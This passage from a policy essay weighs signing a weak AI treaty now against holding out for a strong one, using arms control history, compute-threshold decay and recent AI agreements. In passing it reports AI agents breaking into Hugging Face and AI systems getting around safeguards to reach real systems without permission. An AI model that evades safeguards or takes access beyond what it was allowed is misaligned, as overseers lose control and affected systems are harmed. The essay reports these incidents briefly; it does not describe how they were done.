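| Cluster munitions draft, 2011 (rejected) | A full ban on newer weapons | Ban already in force for willing states; main producers still outside | Norway's separate talks, before the draft |

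Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. There are only seven cases, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them. A random sample of all arms agreements would probably include more that governments signed and forgot.

The cases are also less independent than they look. START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the complete nuclear test ban, the Ottawa treaty and the Additional Protocol all date from between 1991 and 1997. The end of the Cold War made all of them easier to agree, and Iraq's weapons programmes added pressure for at least two. They may reflect one favourable period more than five separate successes for weak treaties. Weak treaties did not prevent governments from agreeing on stronger ones in that period, but this is little evidence of what governments would do while the leading powers remain rivals.

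Whether a weak treaty counts as repaired also depends on when it is judged. An observer in 1983 would have said that governments had left the Geneva Protocol weak for 58 years. An observer in 1931 would have considered the cruiser problem solved, but would have had to reverse that judgment by 1937.

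## Whether AI leaves time for two rounds of negotiation

Signing a weak treaty and strengthening it later takes two rounds of negotiation. Holding out for a strong treaty takes one, but that round can't begin until governments are willing to accept strict limits. Either plan could fail because AI advances faster than diplomats can negotiate.

### How long a strong agreement takes

In 2023 Oliver Guest estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for AI training runs. He started with the average time that five groups of past agreements had taken.

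| Group of agreements | Period counted | Mean, in years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the inspection agreement's entry into force | 9.4 | 20% |
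| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average across the five groups is 4.5 years. The inspection agreements raise it a lot, and their times are measured from when a country joined the treaty, not from when talks began. The other four groups average about 3.3 years. But all five groups contain only agreements that governments completed, so these averages describe how long successful negotiations take. Guest looked for data on how many proposed agreements fail and found none.

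He forecast that governments would sign an AI agreement four years after a risk awareness moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He expected fear to make them hurry, though they might also go slowly while they learned which measures work. He gave a 70% chance that within six months of signing, the agreement would be in effect or governments would be mostly following it informally.

Guest had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, in which some negotiations take much longer than most. If the median is four years, the chance of a signature is about 5% within two years, 25% within three and 70% within five, assuming that governments negotiate seriously. Guest puts the chance of serious negotiations at 40%, so the overall chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm is about 20%.

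Negotiating a weak treaty first would not necessarily delay a strong one. If governments refuse to discuss strict limits until they are alarmed, a weak treaty signed before then uses only years when a strong one was impossible anyway. In that case, it would delay the strong treaty only if it postponed the alarm or hindered the later talks. It could also save time by settling some details in advance. Of the preparations Guest considered, he most favored developing and testing ways to monitor computing power.

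### How far AI could advance in four years

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks would take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in four more years, enough to go from a one-hour task to one that takes about two years of full-time work. In eight years it would grow nearly 17 million-fold, but an extrapolation that long isn't credible.

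METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Models still do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The fast view of AI progress rests partly on another METR study from November 2026, about the AI company Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement,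 in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could intervene, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. If that extrapolation holds, even two years, the short end of Guest's range, would be too long.

Ramez Naam argues for a slower view of AI progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The research group Epoch AI also gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at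 real work?*). In a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that progress could remain limited even after AI does all the research, because millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide and recombine their work.

The forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) falls between these views. It extends the trend in models' test scores and projects that AI will complete tasks about 17 weeks long by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

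Much of the disagreement about how soon AI will automate research is over whether progress on tasks that a computer can grade carries over to tasks that need judgment. Research involves both, so better coding scores don't settle the timing. Governments may have to decide on a treaty before the timing is clear.

### How a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold weakens over time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a training run at the threshold can achieve what would have taken gᵗ times as much compute when governments signed the treaty.

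| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would weaken in this way if its restrictions on research failed. If training efficiency grew 3-fold each year, a run at that limit four years after signing would match a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. If it grew 6-fold each year, the run would match one of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

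The draft's Executive Council could lower the limit, but a lower limit works only while inspectors can find the chips. The draft does not require a sixteen-chip cluster to be declared, and such a cluster can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. If training methods became a hundred times more efficient, a week on that cluster would be enough to train a model that the treaty had originally banned. Efficiency would improve that much in about four years if it tripled every year, or in about two and a half if it grew sixfold every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

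Developers can also make AI more capable without a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, such as letting a trained model work longer on each problem, or fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

In another sense, a fixed limit becomes stricter. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. If companies wanted to continue at that pace, after four years a fixed limit would hold them to 1/625 of the compute they would otherwise use. The treaty would restrict them more each year while giving less protection against any given capability, so they would have a growing reason to oppose it.

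The threshold may not have to fall as fast as the table implies, because defences against AI can improve too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly regulators may need to lower the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing such rules at least once a year. If changing the threshold required a new treaty, and that treaty took the four years Guest expects, regulators would miss several reviews.

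### Why the rates are uncertain

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year. Over four years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 10 if it halved every 14.3 months and about 1,600 if it halved every 4.5 months.

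The figure of 6 times a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models on a single capability scale. They measured how much capability rose with compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and credited the rest of the progress over time to better methods and data. The estimate was 4 times a year based on one family and 20 based on another, because the less capability rose with compute, the more progress they had to credit to better methods. The full range was 1 to 50.

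*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's task lengths to derive a separate estimate of about 3.5 times a year, but this estimate also depends on only two model families.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times per year. It uses the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. This is close to what treaty drafters need to know, because they want to stop others from reproducing a dangerous capability with little compute. But some models that need little compute learn from the output of stronger ones. If a treaty prevented anyone from training the stronger models, this method of catching up would presumably become less useful.

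Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the published estimates, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, the tests soon become too easy, and no estimate fully captures improvements that developers make after the main training run.

A treaty might also slow the decay of its own threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such gains come mainly from scaling up, a cap on training compute would prevent many of them. The evidence is thin, though, because the study extrapolates from small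 experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and companies could keep improving their data under a compute cap.

The four-year factor of 81 is therefore a reasonable illustration, but the real factor could be below 16 or above 10,000. A treaty with a fixed number would rely on a guess about that factor.

### What governments do while they wait

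Delay can also make the eventual agreement worse. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that first choose their own pollution policies and then negotiate. In the negotiation, each region gets what it would have if the talks failed, plus a share of what the agreement gains for both:

payoff = own fallback + bargaining power × (joint value of the agreement − both fallbacks)

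A region can therefore get a better deal by making failure worse for the other side.

In an invented example, two equally powerful states will negotiate limits on AI in two years. An agreement would be worth 100 to them jointly, and each would have 30 if the talks failed. Each expects to get that 30 plus half of what the agreement adds, which is 30 + ½ × (100 − 60) = 50. One state then spends 6 on secret data centres. These would leave its rival with 10 if the talks failed, and would make an agreement worth 4 less because it would be harder to verify. The first state now gets 30 + ½ × (96 − 40) = 58, or 52 after paying for the data centres. Its rival has the same incentive to build. If both build, each gets 10 + ½ × (92 − 20) = 46, or 40 after paying. They still reach an agreement, but each ends up with 10 less than if they had signed before either built.

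Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. They also find that a region with little bargaining power prepares for the talks to fail, so it invests less in cutting pollution. And if each extra ton of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that commits to polluting can push its rival into cutting more. In the model, pollution after a delayed agreement is always higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. Sometimes it is even higher than if they had never negotiated, though in other cases it is lower.

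Barnett fears something similar for AI, since states that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. This is a reason not to hold out for a strong treaty, but also a reason to avoid some weak ones. Beccherle and Tirole note that their analysis applies to a first agreement with loopholes, because states can manoeuvre in the areas it leaves unrestricted. If a treaty promised strict talks in 2030 but did nothing about data centres until then, both sides would have an incentive to build more of them before the talks.

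When an ambitious treaty is impossible, they advise limiting the moves that would make later talks harder. For climate policy, they suggest restrictions on selling pollution permits for future years and on saving permits for later use. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a duty to declare chip stocks and new data centres. However, the model assumes that both sides expect serious negotiations. A government that thinks a strong AI treaty will never happen has no reason to prepare for bargaining over one, although it may build the same data centres for military or commercial reasons.

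### When signing first is better

As before, p is the chance of a strong treaty after signing a weak one, and q is the chance after holding out. Here, both count only strong treaties that arrive before AI has become too dangerous for them to help. A strong treaty that arrives in time has a value of 1, no treaty has a value of 0, and the weak treaty alone has a value of b.

A government that signs first gets the strong treaty with probability p, and otherwise keeps the weak one. Signing first is better when

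p + (1 − p)b > q, or b > (q − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose that the chance of a strong treaty is 0.30 if no weak treaty is signed first (q), and that lock-in reduces it to 0.22 if one is (p). Signing is then the better choice if b, the weak treaty's value as a fraction of the strong one's, is more than 0.08 / 0.78, or about 0.10. If lock-in were more severe and p were only 0.10, b would have to be more than about 0.22. If p is at least as high as q, a weak treaty with any positive value is worth signing.

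These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p, q or b. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a government that holds out may end up with a weak treaty anyway. If that happened in half the cases where it failed to get a strong one, and the late weak treaty was worth as much as an early one, the break-even value would rise from 0.10 to about 0.19. The formula also omits what an early weak treaty achieves before a strong one replaces it. Counting those benefits would lower the break-even value.

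The value of b can even be negative, for example if a treaty leads governments to relax precautions they would otherwise have taken. The values of b and p are also linked, since whatever makes a weak treaty useful by itself may also give negotiators more to build on.

### No time to wait, or no time to correct mistakes

People who want to sign soon can argue that if AI becomes dangerous within a few years, there may be no second round, so governments should take whatever protection they can get now. The formula gives this some support, because lock-in does less harm when a strong treaty is unlikely to arrive in time by either route. If a short deadline cut both chances to a quarter of their earlier values, q would be 0.075 and p would be 0.055, and the break-even value of b would fall to about 0.02.

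Barnett adds that some losses are almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or more chips, but a cluster of just a few can run it. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use much smaller clusters, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A strong treaty would then have to be far more intrusive than one that prevented the model's training. Because he expects no clear warning before a point of no return, he recommends inexpensive steps now, including tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and sharing information between the United States and China.

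Fast AI progress can also be a reason to hold out for a stronger treaty. Members of a weak ozone treaty had time to correct its mistakes. If the first AI treaty is also the last one before the danger arrives, its limits, exemptions and voting rules are the ones that matter. A short deadline may also reduce p more than q. Governments might have only one brief period of alarm in which strict limits are possible. If they spent it negotiating and celebrating a weak treaty, p could be close to zero while q was still 0.075, and the weak treaty would have to be worth at least 0.075 by itself to justify signing it.

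The weak treaty can also lose value before governments agree on a stronger one. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a fixed compute threshold only just excluded a dangerous capability when governments signed, developers could reach that capability a year later with about a third of the permitted compute. A register of chips would lose value more slowly, as smaller clusters became dangerous, and it has no number that governments would need to renegotiate. If the slower forecasts are right, governments may have time to correct either one, but they would also have more time to hold out for a better treaty.

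## What the AI agreements made so far show

Governments have made several international agreements on AI since 2023, but all of them are weak, and no strong treaty has followed. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the oldest agreement is only three years old and arms control treaties often took decades to fix. If a weak agreement is getting in the way of a stronger one, there may be early signs, such as reluctant states using a veto or officials answering calls for a treaty by pointing to the agreement they already have.

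### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It started work on AI in 2019 and opened its convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects principles such as privacy and equality. They must also assess risks to human rights, let people challenge decisions that rely on AI, and make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine.

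The Council of Europe's AI convention has large exemptions. According to the Council's summary, members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only where testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model, or an army could deploy one, with little restriction from the convention.

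The rules for private companies are also loose. A member can apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take "other measures" of its own choosing. This was a compromise between the United States, which wanted the obligations to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to extend them, and the European Union, which wanted them to cover companies too.

A looser text was supposed to attract countries outside Europe, and at first it did. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union is not a member state. It therefore needs at least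 four more ratifications, and even if they all arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

The negotiators accepted weaker terms so that more states would join, but so far none of the five signatories from outside Europe has ratified. This fits Downs's argument that founders do better to start with the most willing states, although a stricter European treaty might also have taken years to be ratified.

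Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments that sign it can say that they support the first binding AI treaty without changing much at home. If they ratified it and it entered into force, its members would start to meet, interpret the text and monitor one another, and might gradually develop common expectations. Portfolio suggests that this prospect makes some governments cautious, which may explain the slow start. If so, they are avoiding the part of the convention most likely to make it stronger. This matters for lock-in because the convention's defenders can't count on regular meetings to strengthen it if governments see those meetings as a reason to stay out.

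But the loose terms have not stopped willing members from doing more. The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations directly to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The optional clauses in the Council's older human rights convention similarly let willing members accept more obligations. That convention took almost three years to enter into force and decades to become strong, so the first two years of the AI convention are weak evidence of how it will develop.

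There is also little sign that the convention has made European politicians think the problem is solved. In November 2026, six months after the European Union ratified it, the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution on AI. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the resolution calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution isn't binding and is mostly about other things, but the Parliament would have had no reason to call for another agreement if it thought the convention was enough.

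### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves once somebody has activated them. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that requires decisions by consensus. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans got around that rule by negotiating elsewhere. The convention is the weak first treaty in this case. It was not about AI, but its consensus rule applies to the talks on autonomous weapons.

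In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists voluntary practices, such as testing weapons and reviewing whether they are lawful, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons objected that it would take the place of binding rules.

The American government had already rejected a binding treaty in 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. The declaration therefore can't have caused American opposition to a treaty, though it could have given other governments an easier option. If many had taken that option, support for a treaty should have fallen. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since the declaration.

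| Year | States in favour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 |
| 2024 | 161 |
| 2025 | 156 |
| 2026 | 163 |

Support has hardly changed, even though the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. The latest calls on states to negotiate an instrument, as the International Committee of the Red Cross describes it in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. The declaration was in place for all three votes, but the American administration had changed by the третий vote, so the switch is better evidence that political will matters than that displacement occurred. Still, voting for a UN resolution commits a government to very little, so the declaration could have made some of these states less willing to work for a treaty.

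The evidence on vetoes is stronger. The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. Seven of them (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

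UN talks on AI "killer robots" ended on 21 November without a ban. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch said the conference was "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

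Two-thirds of the convention's 128 members is 86 states. If nearly all of the 100 or so supporters are members, they could have started treaty negotiations under the two-thirds voting rule that produced the landmine ban, but the consensus rule let opponents stop them. A vote could not have made the United States, Russia or Israel join the result, so the veto blocked a treaty without three of the countries that matter most.

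Supporters of a ban could still leave the talks. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention. Canada invited governments to Ottawa only five months after the weak landmine rules of 1996, but the talks on autonomous weapons are in their thirteenth year. The new mandate gives supporters a reason to stay until 2028, since leaving a process they have just agreed to would look unreasonable. Their staying is probably the best evidence so far that an existing forum can delay a stronger AI agreement. But they may instead be staying because they want the main military powers in the treaty and think a ban without them would do too little.

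According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the long talks had led experts to agree, before the conference, on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Governments that left the talks could save work by starting from this text. But because every member had to agree to it, they would be starting from terms that Russia and the United States could accept.

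### The AI summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but committed to little beyond working together on the risks.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in which they would specify the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on identifying thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them.

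The commitments shrank at later summits. The statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about access to AI, jobs and sustainability. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

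This record counts against the view that weak agreements grow stronger. Governments had a first text, regular meetings and company promises to build on, but within two years they were mostly discussing other subjects. Lock-in does not explain this change well either, because the early warning about catastrophic harm did not persist. The American government's priorities changed in January 2025, and each host chose its own themes. India and France had economic reasons to prefer a summit about opportunities, and they would have had those reasons even without the Bletchley summit.

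The summits may still have taken up ministers' time and attention that could have gone to a treaty. They also produced things that could be useful to negotiators, including a network of public AI safety institutes and the yearly *International AI Safety Report*. Neither depended on the later summits staying focused on safety.

### The United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up very little by agreeing, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither offered the other any way to check compliance.

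The incident channel and dialogue of September 2026 came next, under President Trump, and are also modest. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of that summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, holding out for more would probably have produced nothing.

The channel could lead to something more useful if the two governments set it up well. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. They would likely include cases where an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models did when they attacked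 the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A reporting law would give each government information it might not have now, which inspectors under a later treaty could use.

There was little public sign of this by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

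The November round took place around the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he instead announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he also described the rule more narrowly, as covering "major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which is a vague phrase.

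The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, so it would have had good reason to publicise any firm promise China had won from the Americans.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise expanded in two years from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, and remained in place after a change of American president. This slightly supports the view that weak agreements can grow, but only the promise's scope grew. A promise about every major military action is harder to check than one about nuclear weapons, and neither version limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

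Neither government seems to have used the channel as a reason to do less. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails, but his reason was to keep the American lead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as AI advanced. He also said that everyone should have "no illusions" about the two countries' differences. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination.

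They have not used it as a reason to compete less, either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The day after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for all AI.

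That name could cause problems if negotiators carry it over into a treaty. The American text of the September agreement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for something much narrower and far more dangerous. A ban on developing superintelligence would be a serious proposal in their sense of the word, but would outlaw chatbots in Trump's. Negotiators could define the term, but they would first have to persuade people that it no longer meant what the president had said.

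The promise about military decisions is more likely to cause trouble by reassuring people. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. A voter who heard only that could reasonably conclude that the two governments had dealt with the danger, even though they had left out the training of new models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them another chance to announce something.

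### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". More than 20 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

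The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluations. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass capability thresholds. It does not specify the thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow down AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

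The overlap between the Call's endorsers and the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention gives a small test of whether signing one weak agreement satisfies a government. Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway signed the convention and later endorsed the Call, so signing evidently did not convince them that they had done enough. But by late October none of the four had ratified the convention, which has no verification powers, even though they were asking for a new institution that would have them. This suggests that the main obstacle is political will rather than a lack of treaties to join.

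The Call's wording could influence later talks. The text mentions verification and capability thresholds, which the convention does not. If diplomats start from it, they will have a more ambitious model than most of what governments have agreed so far. A capability threshold would also weaken less than a fixed compute threshold as training became more efficient, although regulators would need reliable tests of capability.

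Campaigners do not seem to have relaxed. In *Statement*, a response to leaders' speeches at the UN that week, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so a declaration would be very unlikely to satisfy him. The reaction of less committed people would be better evidence.

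### Signs of lock-in so far

The table shows which of the five ways a weak treaty might block a stronger one apply to each agreement. "None" means that the available evidence shows no sign of the effect, or that the agreement has no feature that could cause it.

| | Veto | Starting text | Reassurance | Diverted effort | Adaptation by firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Too early | Too early | None | Too early | Too early |
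| Autonomous weapons talks | Clear | Possible | None | Possible | None |
| Military declaration, 2023 | None | Too early | None | Possible | None |
| AI summits | None | None | Unclear | Possible | None |
| US-China agreements | None | Too early | Possible | Too early | None |
| Call for Control | None | Too early | None | Too early | None |

The only clear sign of lock-in comes from the oldest forum, as one would expect if lock-in takes time to develop. It is also the only forum where states have pushed hard for binding limits on something the great powers want. Nobody has proposed such limits under the other agreements, so it is not yet known whether a veto would block them there.

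The last column is nearly empty because none of these agreements yet requires companies to spend money on anything they would later want to protect. For the same reason, the agreements have created few inspectors, auditors or registers that a stronger treaty could use.

Reassurance is the hardest effect to judge from public statements, because ministers are unlikely to say that an agreement has made voters less worried and that they welcome this. Researchers could test for it cheaply by telling some people about the US-China channel, telling others exactly what it leaves out, and asking both groups whether they support limits on training.

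The AI incidents of summer 2026 are one early test of whether governments return to an existing forum after an accident. The leaders who endorsed the Call cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. They asked UN members to build on what existed and to consider creating something new, rather than referring the problem to the Council of Europe or waiting for the next AI summit. A few days later, the United States and China set up a channel of their own. Governments went beyond the earlier agreements in responding to the incidents, but what they produced was also weak.

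## How a first treaty can be written so that it can be strengthened

When governments sign a modest AI treaty, they also agree on how its terms can be changed. Some lawyers and researchers think these rules matter as much as the terms themselves, because drafters can use them to decide in advance what happens when members disagree about making the treaty stricter.

| Device | What happens if members can't agree |
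|---|---|
| Amendment by consensus | The old terms stay |
| Scheduled review | The old terms stay |
| Sunset clause | The treaty ends |
| Majority vote on technical limits | The larger side gets its terms |
| Tacit acceptance | The new terms apply unless enough members object |
| Delegation to experts | The experts' decision stands |
| Duty triggered by a stated danger | The duty applies once somebody establishes that the danger has appeared |

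Under a consensus rule, states that prefer weak terms can keep them by refusing any change. Most of the other devices remove that advantage, which also gives those states a reason not to sign.

### Shorter terms and easier bargaining

The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) why the expected length of a deal affects how soon states reach it. States first bargain over which version of a deal to adopt, and then each has to keep it. If they expect to interact for a long time, keeping the deal is easier, because a state that cheated would lose years of cooperation. But they also bargain harder, because whoever gets the better version will benefit from it for years. In Fearon's model, each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first, even though the delay hurts both.

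A short first treaty should be easier to agree on, because each state gains less by holding out for the text it prefers. Suppose two states each lose 10 a year while they have no AI treaty, and each values its preferred text at 3 a year more than the text its rival prefers. In a five-year treaty, getting its preferred text is worth 15 to a state, so it might hold out for up to a year and a half. In a thirty-year treaty it is worth 90, enough to justify nine years of delay. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the fact that people discount the future.

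Shorter treaties may not reduce the total time spent negotiating. Thirty years of five-year treaties would require six negotiations, and if each caused a delay of a year and a half, the delays would also total nine years. But some protection would arrive sooner. Members could keep the old terms in force while negotiating new ones, but then states content with the old terms would have no reason to hurry.

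Barbara Koremenos, who studies treaty design, adds a reason to limit a treaty's duration in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States often don't know how an agreement's benefits will be divided. They can try it for a fixed period, see who gains, and then renegotiate, but they have to weigh this against the effort of negotiating again. If the results are hard to interpret, the first period should be longer, so that states have time to learn enough before they renegotiate.

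Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever before they had seen how the treaty worked. They compromised on an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. In the same package they called for a complete nuclear test ban by 1996, and negotiators met that deadline. The end date had given states without nuclear weapons some leverage, which they gave up by agreeing to the permanent extension.

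A single trial period suits a treaty whose effects members only need to learn once. AI will probably keep changing, so repeated short terms fit Koremenos's reasoning better than one trial followed by a permanent treaty.

### What happens when a treaty runs out

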